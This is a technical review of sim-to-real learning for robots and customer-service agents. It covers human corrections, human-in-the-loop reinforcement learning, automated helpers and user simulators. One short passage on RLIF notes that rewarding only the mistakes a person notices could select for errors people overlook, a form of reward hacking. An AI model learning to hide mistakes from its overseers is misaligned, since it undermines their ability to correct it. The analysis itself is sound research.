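1. **Train in simulation.** A teacher policy learns by reinforcement learning, with information that no real robot has, such as the exact position of every object. A second policy copies 10,000 of its successful runs for each task, using only the kind of data that real cameras and joint sensors supply. This second policy is the *base policy*, and it never changes afterwards.
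2. **Watch the real robot.** After each action of the base policy, an operator decides whether to intervene. The operators did so about 20% of the time.
3. **Correct it.** The operator moves the arm with a handheld controller. The system records the position of the joints just before and just after the correction.
4. **Learn the difference.** A second network, the *residual policy*, learns to predict the "after" position minus the "before" position. If the arm holds a table leg 2 mm to the left of its hole and the operator shifts it right, the residual policy learns the joint movement that makes up those 2 mm.
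5. **Learn when to apply it.** A *gate* learns from the same recordings to predict whether the operator would have intervened. If so, the robot adds the residual policy's output to the base policy's action. Otherwise it carries out the base policy's action alone.

The gate matters because most steps need no correction. A residual policy that learned from every step would train mostly on zeros and learn to do almost nothing. In a task that involved screwing in a table leg, the robot succeeded in 85% of trials with the gate and 55% without it. Across four tasks, average success was 81% with the gate and 82% when a person decided when to apply the residual policy, so the gate's timing was about as good as a person's.

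The four tasks are steps in assembling a small table, and each method had 20 real-world trials per task. The strongest alternative was Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), which retrains the whole policy and gives the corrections extra weight.

| Task | Corrections | Domain randomisation and data augmentation | IWR | TRANSIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the tabletop into a corner | 62 | 35% | 65% | 100% |
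| Grasp a leg | 434 | 60% | 40% | 95% |
| Insert the leg | 489 | 15% | 40% | 45% |
| Screw the leg in | 58 | 35% | 40% | 85% |
| Average | | 36% | 46% | 81% |

Insertion is the exception, with TRANSIC succeeding 9 times in 20 and IWR 8 times, which is no real difference, even though this task had the most corrections. The first half of the corrections raised TRANSIC's success rate from 5% to 35%, and the second half raised it only to 45%. One likely reason is that the policy receives the shapes of objects and the position of the arm but no force readings, which more corrections cannot replace. Ma and colleagues' peg-inserting arm relied heavily on such readings.

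Jiang and colleagues also deliberately exaggerated five gaps between simulation and reality. They added noise to the camera data, made the joints stop short of their targets, fitted gripper fingers 9 cm shorter, stuck high-friction tape to the tabletop, and swapped a table leg for a light bulb. TRANSIC averaged 77% success across the five, while IWR averaged 18%. The operators used the same procedure whether the fault lay in the camera, the motors or the friction. This is an advantage over system identification, in which engineers have to know what to measure. But these gaps were easy to observe because each was present in every run.

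### Why fine-tuning can erase what simulation taught

A plausible explanation for IWR's poor results is that fine-tuning on corrections may also have changed actions that already worked, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. A neural network stores all its behaviour in the same weights. Fine-tuning adjusts those weights to reproduce a few hundred actions, nearly all from moments when the agent was failing, and little of this data covers the rest of the task.

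In the grasping task, for example, the policy started with a 60% success rate. IWR reached 65% with half of the corrections but fell to 40% with all of them, while TRANSIC rose to 95% on the same data. With 20 trials per figure, chance could explain some of IWR's fall, but its results also levelled off or declined in two of the other three tasks. TRANSIC avoids this problem because it freezes the base policy so that corrections cannot alter it, and the robot still uses that policy whenever the gate stays closed.

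Developers can also keep the old behaviour in the training data. *GeCo-SRT* (2026) freezes the base policy and trains a separate module on a mix of corrections and the original simulated runs. This module adjusts how the robot interprets its camera data. All tasks share the module, so what it learns from corrections on one task can help with the next.

### Residual policies since TRANSIC

Later work has found weaknesses in both the gate and the copied corrections. *ReDex* (Li, Tabatabaee and colleagues, 2026) tested a five-fingered robot hand trained in simulation to flip objects and turn screwdrivers. The base policy flipped a real block in 4 of 25 attempts. With a gated residual policy like TRANSIC's added, the hand succeeded in 3 of 25, because the gate rarely opened. On the screwdriver task, though, the same method raised average progress towards a full turn from 26% to 42%.

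A gate can stay closed because its training data came from the wrong moments. In *When, Where, and What to Correct*, Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026) trained one gate on what the robot observed during corrections, and it never opened in ten unassisted runs. By the time a correction is under way, the person has already moved the arm somewhere it might not have gone alone. A second gate, trained on the five steps before each intervention, opened in all ten runs. However, it anticipated only 17 of 36 corrections in recordings of one task that it had not trained on. Li and colleagues suggest that their own result had another cause, the small number of corrections they had to learn from.

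ReDex does not use a gate. The operator loosens one finger with a keyboard command and pushes it into place by hand while the base policy keeps moving the others. A new policy then learns from complete successful runs, including the parts where the base policy acted alone, so the training data still includes normal operation. Operators cannot feel how hard the robot's fingertips press, so sensors measure the force. ReDex then sets the finger's target in the training data slightly beyond its actual position, in proportion to the force, so that the finger presses about as hard without the operator's help.

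After this training, the hand flipped two objects in 43 of 50 attempts, up from 7, and average progress on three screwdrivers rose from 26% to 95%. For the block, the 30 runs used in training contained only 2.4 minutes of hands-on guidance, not counting failed attempts and resets. Removing the gate does not explain all of the improvement, because the new policy also plans 16 steps at a time, while the gated one planned a single step. However, each object needed its own policy, and Li and colleagues warn that the new policies may have lost some of the generality that simulation gave the old one.

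Singh and colleagues question whether agents should copy corrections at all. They tested each policy 12 times on each of three precision tasks. The base policy succeeded in 12 of its 36 attempts, and adding a residual policy that copied the corrections gave 11 successes. The robot succeeded 27 times when the corrections determined only when to adjust its movement and in which directions, and reinforcement learning chose the adjustment itself. The copying policy could also move the arm in more directions, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of copying.

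Independent evidence suggests that corrections are poor examples to copy. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three tasks. The people's corrections were worse than their own demonstrations of the same tasks. Some corrections also followed a different plan from the robot's, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot was learning to grasp it from the right. Copying these corrections can train a policy toward two conflicting approaches.

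TRANSIC copied corrections and still gained 45 points over randomised simulation, perhaps because of the kind of error it had to correct. A simulator with the wrong friction or finger length tends to produce the same mistake repeatedly, and a copied shift can cancel it. Singh and colleagues' base policies had learned from human demonstrations and mostly failed at the last few millimetres, where the right adjustment depends on exactly how the attempt is going. *SPARR* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning on the real robot to train the residual policy, which takes additional robot time, but its base policies are assembly policies from a simulator.

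### Learning during deployment

TRANSIC collects its corrections first and then lets the robot work alone. Other systems, such as Sirius from *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022), keep learning while the robot does its job. In Sirius, a person watches the robot and intervenes when necessary, so the work gets done even while the policy is weak. Meanwhile, the next policy trains on all the data collected so far, and it replaces the current one at the end of the round.

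Sirius weights its data so that corrections, a small share of the recordings, get half of the total weight. It gives no weight to the 15 robot actions before each intervention, because the robot had probably already gone wrong by then. Those actions take about two seconds, the operator's average reaction time. Singh and colleagues' gate learned from almost the same moments that Sirius gives no weight. The two choices are compatible, because the robot's observations just before an intervention are a useful warning sign even though its actions then are bad examples to imitate.

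Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks and two real ones, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. After three rounds, it had the highest success rate of the methods they compared on all four tasks, and people had to do a smaller share of the work. However, each task had only one operator, who had to watch the robot constantly. *ARMADA* (2025) adds automatic failure detection, so one person can look after several robots. Over two rounds of fine-tuning, its intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, but it also started from a higher rate, which left more room to fall.

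Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training in Deployment*, shortened the cycle further. Their system, TIDE, releases a new version of the policy after every five successful runs, and the robot switches to it before the next run. TIDE also labels each stretch of 50 actions as produced by the person or the policy, and leaves out mixed stretches. The policy learns to act in either manner, and TIDE has it act in the human manner when it works alone.

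These labels let the policy learn from its own successes without treating them as equal to a person's actions. This matters because people controlled few of the recorded steps, only 3.7% when the robot learned to insert screwdriver bits. The final policy completed 80% of that task's stages on average, compared with 65% without the labels and 67.5% when it learned only from the parts of the new data where a person was in control.

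Training on eight high-end processors, TIDE needed less than an hour for each of four two-armed tasks, such as folding a towel. Its final policies were about as good as those the team got by collecting data for the same length of time and training afterwards, so the benefit is speed. The drawback is that the robot starts using each new policy within minutes, before anyone has tested it.

Sirius and TIDE both start from human demonstrations rather than a simulator, and TIDE keeps mixing those demonstrations into its training. An agent trained in a simulator could reuse its simulated runs in the same way, as *GeCo-SRT* does, but the Sirius and TIDE results do not show how well that would work.

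### What corrections cannot supply

An operator can correct only what happens while they are watching. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 runs, 100 supervised runs have about a 10% chance of including it, and even then the agent gets a single example. ReDex and TIDE make this worse by training only on successful runs, so a failure the operator could not rescue never reaches the training data. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that this filtering may bias what the policy learns.

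People also miss errors that happen in plain view. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared the moments when their eight participants intervened with the moments when they did not. The quality of the robot's latest action was nearly the same in both, but participants stepped in after the robot had stalled or slipped back for a while. A bad action that looks like progress, such as pressing a part in at a slight angle, could go uncorrected. Sirius and TIDE would then add it to the training data as normal behaviour, and the agent would learn to repeat it.

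The same problem could arise at a help desk. A supervisor who corrected an agent's replies by rewriting them before customers saw them would probably notice a repetitive conversation sooner than a fluent reply that misstated the refund rules. The robot experiments do not show how large this problem would be for language-model agents.

Other failures happen too fast for a person to correct. Kelly and colleagues warn that their method does not suit tasks where a person cannot quickly recognise danger and react to it. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres in the two seconds that Sirius's operator needed.

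Finally, some tasks are beyond the person's ability. The favourable DAgger bound depends on an expert who can recover from the agent's mistakes, and TRANSIC assumes that an operator can help the real robot succeed. Copying an operator also tends to limit an agent to the operator's level. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' experiment, the trained policies chose actions at least as good as the human corrections in the same situations, so copying those corrections exactly would have limited them.

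Operators can sometimes improve a skill that they could not teach from scratch. Li and colleagues found it hard to guide a whole robot hand through turning a screwdriver, because adjusting one finger disturbed the others. But they could correct one finger at a time while the base policy moved the rest. The policy had already learned to coordinate the fingers in simulation, so the operator only had to recognise a bad grip and know how to improve it.

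## How much human labour does reinforcement learning on the real task need?

An agent that copies a person's corrections can usually do little better than that person. If it learns by trial and error on the real task instead, it can keep any action that earns more reward, including ones the person never thought of. It also practises with real friction and real motors, so it isn't misled by errors in simulated physics. But a robot that starts from scratch may try for hours without succeeding, and may break something in the meantime, so a person watches it and takes over when it gets stuck or is about to do damage.

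### HIL-SERL

The best-known system of this kind is HIL-SERL, from Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. For each task, an operator first steers the arm to produce about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier trained on these examples then supplies the reward, which is positive when the task looks complete and zero otherwise. The operator also gives 20 to 30 demonstrations. Training then works as follows:

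1. The robot acts on its current policy while the operator watches, holding a 3D mouse.
2. If the robot gets stuck or heads for a state it cannot recover from, the operator takes over for a few steps and then lets go.
3. The system stores the data in two *replay buffers*. One starts with the demonstrations and also receives the operator's corrections. The other receives everything that happens during training, corrections included.
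4. A learning program draws half of each training batch from each buffer, updates the policy and periodically sends the new version to the robot.

Storing corrections in both buffers gives them more weight than the robot's own attempts. The learning is *off-policy*, meaning it can use actions that the current policy did not choose. A second network, the *critic*, estimates the value of each action as the immediate reward plus a discount times the value of the action the policy would take next. If the discount is 0.97 and success is worth 1, an action 20 steps before success is worth about 0.54, and one 40 steps before is worth about 0.30. The policy shifts towards actions with higher values, so it can drop a clumsy correction once it finds a quicker way, whereas a policy trained with HG-DAgger would keep copying the correction.

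Luo and colleagues trained twelve skills, and each reached a 100% success rate. Policies that imitated the same amount of human data averaged 49.7%. Some of the results were:

| Task | Training time | Imitation | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Grasp and insert a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Fit a car dashboard part with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
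| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |

The policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds compared with 9.6 for imitation. The twelve skills took just under 24 hours of training in total, or about two hours each. The Jenga policy learned from 30 demonstrations without live corrections, because correcting a fast-moving whip would have been impractical.

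Operators intervene often at first and less as the policy improves, but they can still control the robot for a large share of a training run. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, ran HIL-SERL on five tasks of their own. Training took 81 minutes per task on average, and a person controlled 47.1% of the robot's steps, or roughly 40 minutes per task. Average success was only 58.0%.

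In two other comparisons, the human share was 34% and 54%, with success rates of 81% and 84%. All three comparisons come from overlapping groups at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and each group was proposing an improvement on HIL-SERL. A separate team in Beijing got HIL-SERL to succeed in all 50 attempts on each of six tasks after 6 to 70 minutes of training, but with every object starting in the same place. The perfect scores are therefore reproducible under easy conditions, and how far they extend probably depends on the task, the training time and the operator's skill.

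### When a rescue hides a mistake

Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly finishing the task in long takeovers, because this inflates the critic's estimates and can make training unstable. For example, if the robot tilts a memory card in its gripper and the operator straightens it and finishes the job, the attempt counts as a success, and the critic may give some of the credit to the movement that tilted the card.

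Liu, Liu and colleagues tried to correct the error automatically. Their method, PACT, uses a model of task progress to find where an attempt started to go wrong before a person took over. It then checks whether the critic rates the robot's action above the person's at the moment of takeover. If so, PACT lowers the values of the actions in the faulty stretch, reducing the last ones most. It also trains the policy directly towards the person's action and away from its own. Average success rose from 58.0% to 82.5%, and the human share of steps fell from 47.1% to 32.3%.

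A simpler solution is to penalise the takeover itself. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives a reward of −1 for the step just before a person intervenes and 0 for every other step, so the agent learns to avoid situations in which people step in. The method needs no success classifier, and the person's correction doesn't have to be good. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, an agent that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment. With RLIF, the critic passes part of the penalty back to earlier actions, so the agent learns not to get that close.

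RLIF works only if the timing of interventions is informative. Luo, Dong and colleagues tested this with simulated helpers, which usually stepped in when their own action looked clearly better than the agent's. In a simulated walking task, one helper scored only about 20% of a reference score. The agent that learned from it with RLIF scored 103%, while one trained with HG-DAgger scored 12%. When the helper stepped in at random moments instead, the RLIF agent scored 19%.

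The helper walked poorly, but it could be much better at judging when to step in, because it made that decision using a separate estimate of value. Results got worse when that estimate was less accurate. With a real person helping a real robot arm, RLIF learned in 20 minutes to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, succeeding every time, and it learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success. These results are encouraging, but two tasks are too few to show that people generally time their interventions well enough.

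RLIF also has an oversight weakness, because it doesn't penalise the agent for mistakes that the person doesn't notice. Reinforcement learning could therefore select for mistakes that people overlook, much as it selects for behaviour that exploits a simulator's faults.

### How people intervene

RLIF's simulated helpers react to single bad actions, whereas the people whom Teegavarapu and colleagues studied reacted to stalled progress. Their corrections were also slow, with a correcting action leading on average to a route 3.16 times as long as the best one from the same point, compared with 1.91 times in people's demonstrations. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal than when the person took control. The participants were familiar with steering robots, so inexperience is not an obvious explanation. Taking over partway through the robot's attempt may be harder than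 starting afresh.

This creates a second fidelity gap, between simulated helpers and real ones. Researchers often test learning methods on simulated helpers because human studies are slow. To find out whether such tests can be trusted, Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise the training of six methods on two simulated tasks. They then repeated the comparison with three kinds of simulated helper:

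- A helper that stepped in at random made HIL-SERL look better than it did with people.
- A helper that reacted to single bad actions favoured HG-DAgger.
- A helper that reacted to a lack of progress over several steps put all six methods in the same order as the people did.

A developer who relied on either of the first two could choose the wrong method. The third is the best available guide, but it still predicts individual takeovers badly. A person was intervening in only 17.5% of the moments it flagged, and it flagged 61% of the moments when a person was intervening. Its perfect ranking is also based on just four people and two tasks.

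In the human comparison, neither HIL-SERL nor RLIF learned the tasks within the budget of 8,000 to 12,000 steps. Other real-robot experiments with similar methods have used 18,000 to 82,000 steps, so this result is better evidence of how quickly the methods learn than of what they can eventually achieve.

Teegavarapu and colleagues' own method, Q-OIL, gives the agent a small bonus for actions like the person's. With a single critic, the bonus would spread back to the mistakes that caused the takeover, and the agent would in effect learn to make them. Q-OIL therefore uses two critics. One learns only from the task's reward, and the other adds the bonus but takes its estimates of future reward from the first, so the bonus applies only to the steps the person controlled. The bonus fades as takeovers become rarer. On a two-armed task of putting a bottle into a backpack's side pocket, Q-OIL succeeded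 in 50% of attempts, while a method without the bonus never succeeded. The person controlled 18.1% of training steps with Q-OIL and 25.2% with the other method.

Corrections are harder still on a humanoid robot. In *ROVE* (2026), an operator wearing a headset and motion-capture equipment has to match the robot's pose before taking over its whole body and both hands. Even skilled operators hesitate, pull a hand back or briefly continue the failing movement. Policies trained with HG-DAgger imitated this behaviour, and were hesitant and less successful than policies trained on demonstrations alone.

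ROVE divides each rescued attempt into the robot's own actions, the operator's adjustment and the recovery. It places a large penalty at the end of the adjustment, so both the robot's error and the operator's fumbling count as leading to failure, while the recovery does not. The critic also gives more weight to the better outcomes observed in similar situations, instead of averaging good and bad recoveries. Over three rounds, success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at wiping a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. The method makes better use of human labour but still needs it, since people had to supply new corrections in every round.

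### Automating the helper

If people mostly step in when progress stalls, a program might be able to detect stalls too. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) built such a program in *UniIntervene*. Using recordings of successful and failed attempts, they trained a network to estimate how close the robot is to finishing, on a scale from 0 to 1. A single drop in this estimate can be harmless, for example when the robot loosens its grip to grasp again, so UniIntervene adds up how far the last eight changes fell short of an expected rise of 0.005 per step, giving recent steps more weight. It scales the total by the progress still to be made, which makes it less likely to interrupt a robot that has almost finished.

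When progress stalls for long enough, UniIntervene searches a memory of 120 to 240 earlier situations for the one most like the present. The memory pairs each situation with a better state that the robot reached later in the same recording. Another network then steers the arm towards that state for eight steps. A person still takes over if the situation is unsafe or unfamiliar.

Adding UniIntervene to HIL-SERL cut the human share of steps on five tasks from 34.3% to 14.6%. Success rose from 81% to 88%, but with only 100 test attempts for each method, chance could easily explain that difference. The reduction in human control is much larger and appeared on all five tasks. However, the human share was measured only in the new training runs, so it leaves out the human work in the recordings that filled the memory.

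AutoSERL, from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, takes the person out of the correction loop altogether. Its rules need one demonstration and no trained model of progress:

- **Straying.** A window of positions slides along the demonstrated path as the attempt goes on. If the gripper is more than 2 cm from the nearest position in the window, and that position lies ahead, the robot moves to within 5 mm of it.
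- **Getting stuck.** If the robot makes less than 5 mm of progress along the contact part of the path in 20 steps, it returns to a safe point and replays that part of the demonstration.
- **Stopping.** Once the robot succeeds in an attempt with fewer than ten interventions, the program turns off all help for the rest of training.

The policies succeeded in 50 of 50 attempts on each of six tasks, including inserting plugs, hanging up a spoon and opening a drawer. Training took no longer than with HIL-SERL on five of the six, and on the spoon task it took 35 minutes instead of 70. With the same training time but no interventions, reinforcement learning with 20 demonstrations never succeeded on four of the tasks. The plug insertion policy took 54 steps, compared with 99 in the demonstration.

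This is good evidence that simple rules can replace a person's nudges on simple tasks. But the main tests never varied the starting positions, and a person still labelled each attempt as a success or failure.

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the successor to UniIntervene, uses a scheduler to choose among three controllers: the policy being trained, a correction that returns the arm to a demonstrated path, and a task-specific program made of movements such as reaching and gripping. The scheduler learns which controller works best in each situation, with a small penalty for using help. It also occasionally leaves the policy unassisted, because it could not otherwise detect that the policy had improved. A person can still override all three controllers for safety.

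Lin and colleagues compared the four methods on five tasks:

| Method | What triggers help | What usually provides it | Success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | The operator's judgement | The operator | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | Straying from a path or getting stuck on it | Motion planning and replay | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | Stalled progress | A network trained on past recoveries | 83.7% | 18.8% |
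| UniIntervene++ | A learned choice between controllers | A path correction or task program | 89.7% | 0.8% |

AutoSERL was designed to work without a person, but here it needed one for a seventh of its steps. In one attempt at moving a ring, the gripper closed without grasping it. AutoSERL guided the arm back to the demonstrated path but did not reopen the gripper, so the robot reached the target without the ring. UniIntervene++ opened the gripper and tried again.

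Despite the 0.8% figure, the robot needed about as much help with UniIntervene++ as with HIL-SERL. Automatic or human help controlled 56% of training steps with UniIntervene++, slightly more than the human share with HIL-SERL. When Lin and colleagues removed the task program, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested. The 0.8% does not include any work that went into preparing that program.

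### Is human help only a training aid?

There is a fairly strong case that a single, unchanging task needs human help only during training. Final tests of these methods generally run without any help, and the best policies do well in them. While UniIntervene++ trained on moving a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91%, and its success rate without help rose from zero to 88%. The person was in control for about 24 seconds of that 131-minute run, or 0.3% of the time.

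Someone still had to be ready to provide those 24 seconds of control. Most of the takeovers came early in training, when the policy was most likely to do something unsafe. If a person has to watch the whole run, counting only their time in control understates the labour and overstates the saving from automation. Automation reduces this labour when one person can watch several robots, or can leave once the dangerous early period is over. None of the comparisons above reports how many hours of watching each method saved.

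The replacements also depend on earlier human work. AutoSERL follows a person's demonstration, UniIntervene returns to states from past recordings, and UniIntervene++ uses both a demonstration and a task program. Even *ReF-HIL* (September 2026) begins each task with 20 human demonstrations and continues with human corrections. The automation is still useful because one demonstration can guide hundreds of attempts, but a new task requires new human work, and a changed version of an old task may too.

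All these methods were also tested on short tasks that someone could easily reset, mostly with one robot arm at a table. Deng and colleagues expect recovery to be less reliable for failures missing from the memory, and they still want people to handle rare or dangerous ones. Liu, Yu and colleagues doubt that a single demonstration is enough for tasks that can fail in many different ways. A simulator could easily supply some of that variety, but the automatic helper would then be unprepared for failures the simulator doesn't reproduce.

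A help-desk agent would be harder to train this way. A robot's operator can put the plug back and start again, but nobody can unsend a message to a customer, and a refund may be difficult to recover. A supervisor would probably have to approve such actions before they took effect, which would require labour even when the agent was right.

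## Can data from the real world make the simulator itself more faithful?

Developers can use recorded conversations with real customers to improve the user simulator without sending any customer a wrong refund. Robot developers can likewise use logs from a real site to improve their simulators. A better simulator helps every agent that later trains in it, whereas a person's correction usually helps one policy.

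### Profiles of real users

*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) drew on about 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. For each of 7,275 users, GPT-4o wrote a profile of up to 15 commands about how that person communicates, with examples from their messages. One command is to repeat words for emphasis, as in "the most the most famous food". Another language model can then play a customer when given a profile and a task.

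To test the profiles, the team had GPT-4o recreate 600 real conversations, with and without the original user's profile. GPT-4o also judged whether each recreation matched the original on five aspects. With the profiles, the overall share of matches rose from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time either way. On the other four aspects, the average match rate rose from 6.9% to 33.3%, a large gain, but two-thirds of the verdicts were still negative.

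The test also favoured the profiles, because in 530 of the 600 cases GPT-4o had written the profile partly or wholly from the conversation that the simulator was recreating. The team removed quotations from that conversation but kept the commands. The result shows that a simulator can use a profile to imitate a person's style, but not how well the profile predicts that person's next conversation.

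Zhu and colleagues then assigned profiles at random to six simulator models on τ-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. Compared with the same tasks without profiles, the agent's success fell by an average of 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks. They call this a realistic stress test, but they had no human customers to compare it with. The largest fall, 15.5 points in retail, came with gpt-oss-20b, which they say ignores the message containing the profile. Without that model, the average fall shrinks to 1.1 points in retail but grows to 5.3 in airline.

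Some of the new failures were informative. A terse customer asked the agent to cancel "the reservations as listed" without naming the two they meant, and the agent cancelled four. In another task, the simulator was supposed to play a customer who demands a refund five times and then gives up without cancelling, but, using a hesitant person's profile, it agreed to cancel straight away. That failure lowers the agent's score even though the simulator caused it.

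The profiles have a clearer advantage over the emotional instructions in τ-bench's original scripts. When told to be "extremely distraught", Llama 3-70b added stage directions about sobbing, while GPT-4o wrote only that it was really upset. Removing such instructions raised success on retail tasks by 7 points on average, twice the effect of adding profiles. Examples from real messages help because they show how strong a trait should be.

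### Language models trained to imitate users

A profile doesn't change the model, so a model trained to be a helpful assistant still plays the customer. Naous, Laban and colleagues instead trained a model to write the user's side of a conversation (*Flipping the Dialogue*, 2025). They prepared 384,336 WildChat conversations and had GPT-4o summarise each user's goal in general terms. Their model, UserLM-8B, learned to predict each user message from the goal and the conversation so far, and to output an end marker where the person had stopped writing.

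A GPT-4o assistant's success on coding and maths problems fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when UserLM-8B replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user. A more realistic simulated user could cause this drop, but so could one that explains the problems badly.

There is better evidence that imitation makes a simulator useful for training. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small assistant, changing only the simulated user between copies. They had 283 people work on writing tasks with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn.

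The assistant trained with a role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons with the original assistant, so training produced no detectable benefit. The assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on WildChat won 58.1% against the original and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-playing model. Real data therefore made the simulator more useful for training, at least for writing. The study did not test whether this holds for tasks that depend on order numbers and company rules.

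### Why specialised simulators scored badly on τ-bench

On such tasks, however, all four specialised simulators in Zhou and colleagues' τ-bench study scored below the best general model on the User-Sim Index. The general model scored 76.0, while the specialised simulators scored 67.2 (CoSER-8B), 62.0 (UserLM-8B), 59.8 (HumanLike-7B) and 46.9 (HumanLM-opinion).

Model size is a weak explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of similar size, scored 69.5, higher than all four. HumanLike-7B is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B and scored almost ten points lower, so the fine-tuning probably lowered its score. A larger UserLM might still do better. When Suh and colleagues enlarged their fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters, the assistant trained with it won 75.0% of comparisons against the original assistant on an automated benchmark, up from 68.4%. Larger role-playing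 simulators brought no significant gain.

The training data is a more convincing explanation. UserLM-8B learned from people asking ChatGPT for help, and the goals it trained on deliberately left out details. A τ-bench customer, by contrast, has exact instructions and must reveal the right detail at the right time. Naous and colleagues also started from a model with no training in following instructions, because this made it imitate people's messages more closely. That choice may have made UserLM-8B worse at keeping to a script. CoSER-8B learned role-playing from a literary dataset, which is also very different from customer service.

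The index explains part of the difference too, as the separate scores from Zhou and colleagues show:

| Score | DeepSeek-V3.1 | CoSER-8B | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 45.1 | 37.8 | 30.8 |
| Information | 86.6 | 71.5 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 71.6 | 56.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 87.6 | 69.9 | 80.0 |
| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 63.3 | 67.4 |
| Agent's success rates | 88.1 | 89.1 | 86.0 |
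| Index | 76.0 | 67.2 | 62.0 |

The largest part of UserLM-8B's deficit, about two-fifths, came from how it gave out information. Both specialised models predicted the agent's success rates about as accurately as DeepSeek-V3.1. The other two had average errors of 19 and 22 points, compared with 12 for DeepSeek-V3.1, so the index alone does not explain their poor results.

Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) got a much worse result for UserLM in *CUEing User Simulators*. They used human conversations from the same study, in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time, but ran the simulators on a later version of the benchmark. With UserLM as the customer, the agent's overall success rate was 39 points away from the human figure. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the overall error was at most about 14 points. A simulator's accuracy evidently depends a great deal on its set-up, so a developer cannot rely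 on a published score without checking it in their own set-up.

Kantharuban and Mueller also tested RealUserSim's profiles and their own method, CUE. It compresses a real conversation into a list of numbers, from which a small model generates commands for the simulator. It can also generate new lists, to represent customers who are not in the data. The table gives the error in the agent's overall success rate, in percentage points, when the simulator was not replaying a particular person:

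| Model playing the customer | No profile | RealUserSim | CUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 31 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 35 | 32 |

With Gemini, RealUserSim's profiles made the simulated customer slightly harder for a judging model to tell from a person, but they made the success rate less accurate. They also changed who caused the failures, as labelled by Kantharuban and Mueller. The share attributed to the customer differed from the human share by 63 points with the profiles and 12 points without them. The two researchers were comparing a rival method with their own, so an independent test would be valuable. But CUE also made the Llama simulator less accurate, so the problem isn't confined to RealUserSim.

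### Digital copies of physical sites

Robot developers can build a digital copy of a particular kitchen or warehouse. Cameras or laser scanners record the layout, software turns the recordings into three-dimensional shapes, and engineers add properties such as mass and friction. They then apply system identification to the whole site, not just the robot, until the copy matches the real robot's logs.

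This calibration can continue after deployment. Dong and colleagues envisage a cycle in which an agent practises in a virtual environment, starts work, and sends back data that makes that environment more realistic.

A scan captures surfaces but misses hidden mechanisms, such as the soft-close damper in the office drawer, and fitting the simulated copy to logs cannot add them. The copy also becomes outdated when someone moves a shelf. Even an accurate copy can cover too narrow a range of conditions for training, so engineers may still need to randomise it.

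Recorded people cause a different problem because they cannot react. Suppose a log shows a warehouse worker walking past a robot that had stopped for them. If a new policy keeps the robot moving, the replayed worker walks into it, although a real worker might have stepped aside. A new policy might also startle a real worker into a dangerous movement that the log doesn't contain. To simulate either reaction, engineers have to replace the recording with a model of the worker.

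### Learned models as simulators

A learned video model is a world model that predicts a robot's next camera images from its earlier images and actions, so no engineer has to specify shapes and friction. To simulate a whole task, the model takes its own prediction and the policy's next action as its next input. Video models are attractive for simulating objects that are hard to describe with equations, such as a crumpled towel.

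Because each prediction builds on the last, small errors can accumulate until a cup in the video changes shape or disappears. Images also don't show how heavy an object is or how hard a gripper is pressing, so a convincing video can show the wrong outcome for a tight insertion. When the video is wrong, developers have no friction setting to correct, so they usually need more recordings, particularly of failures.

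Software agents can train in similar models that predict text, such as the next web page or a database's reply. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 99% accuracy for single steps in simple, structured text environments. If errors were independent, a 50-step run would have a 61% chance of having no errors, and a 100-step run would have a 37% chance. Real websites are less regular, so long runs there are likely to be less reliable.

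A help desk can avoid most of this difficulty by running a test copy of its order database, which uses the same code as the original. Its developers then need a learned model only to simulate the customer.

### Reactions to a new agent

How customers behave in recorded conversations depends partly on the agent they were talking to. They may be patient because the old agent rarely made mistakes, and simulated customers based on their messages may stay patient with a new agent that makes many. Training adds to the problem because the agent changes with every update. Suh and colleagues warn that a simulator has to remain realistic throughout training, and suggest retraining it or starting short simulations from points in real conversations.

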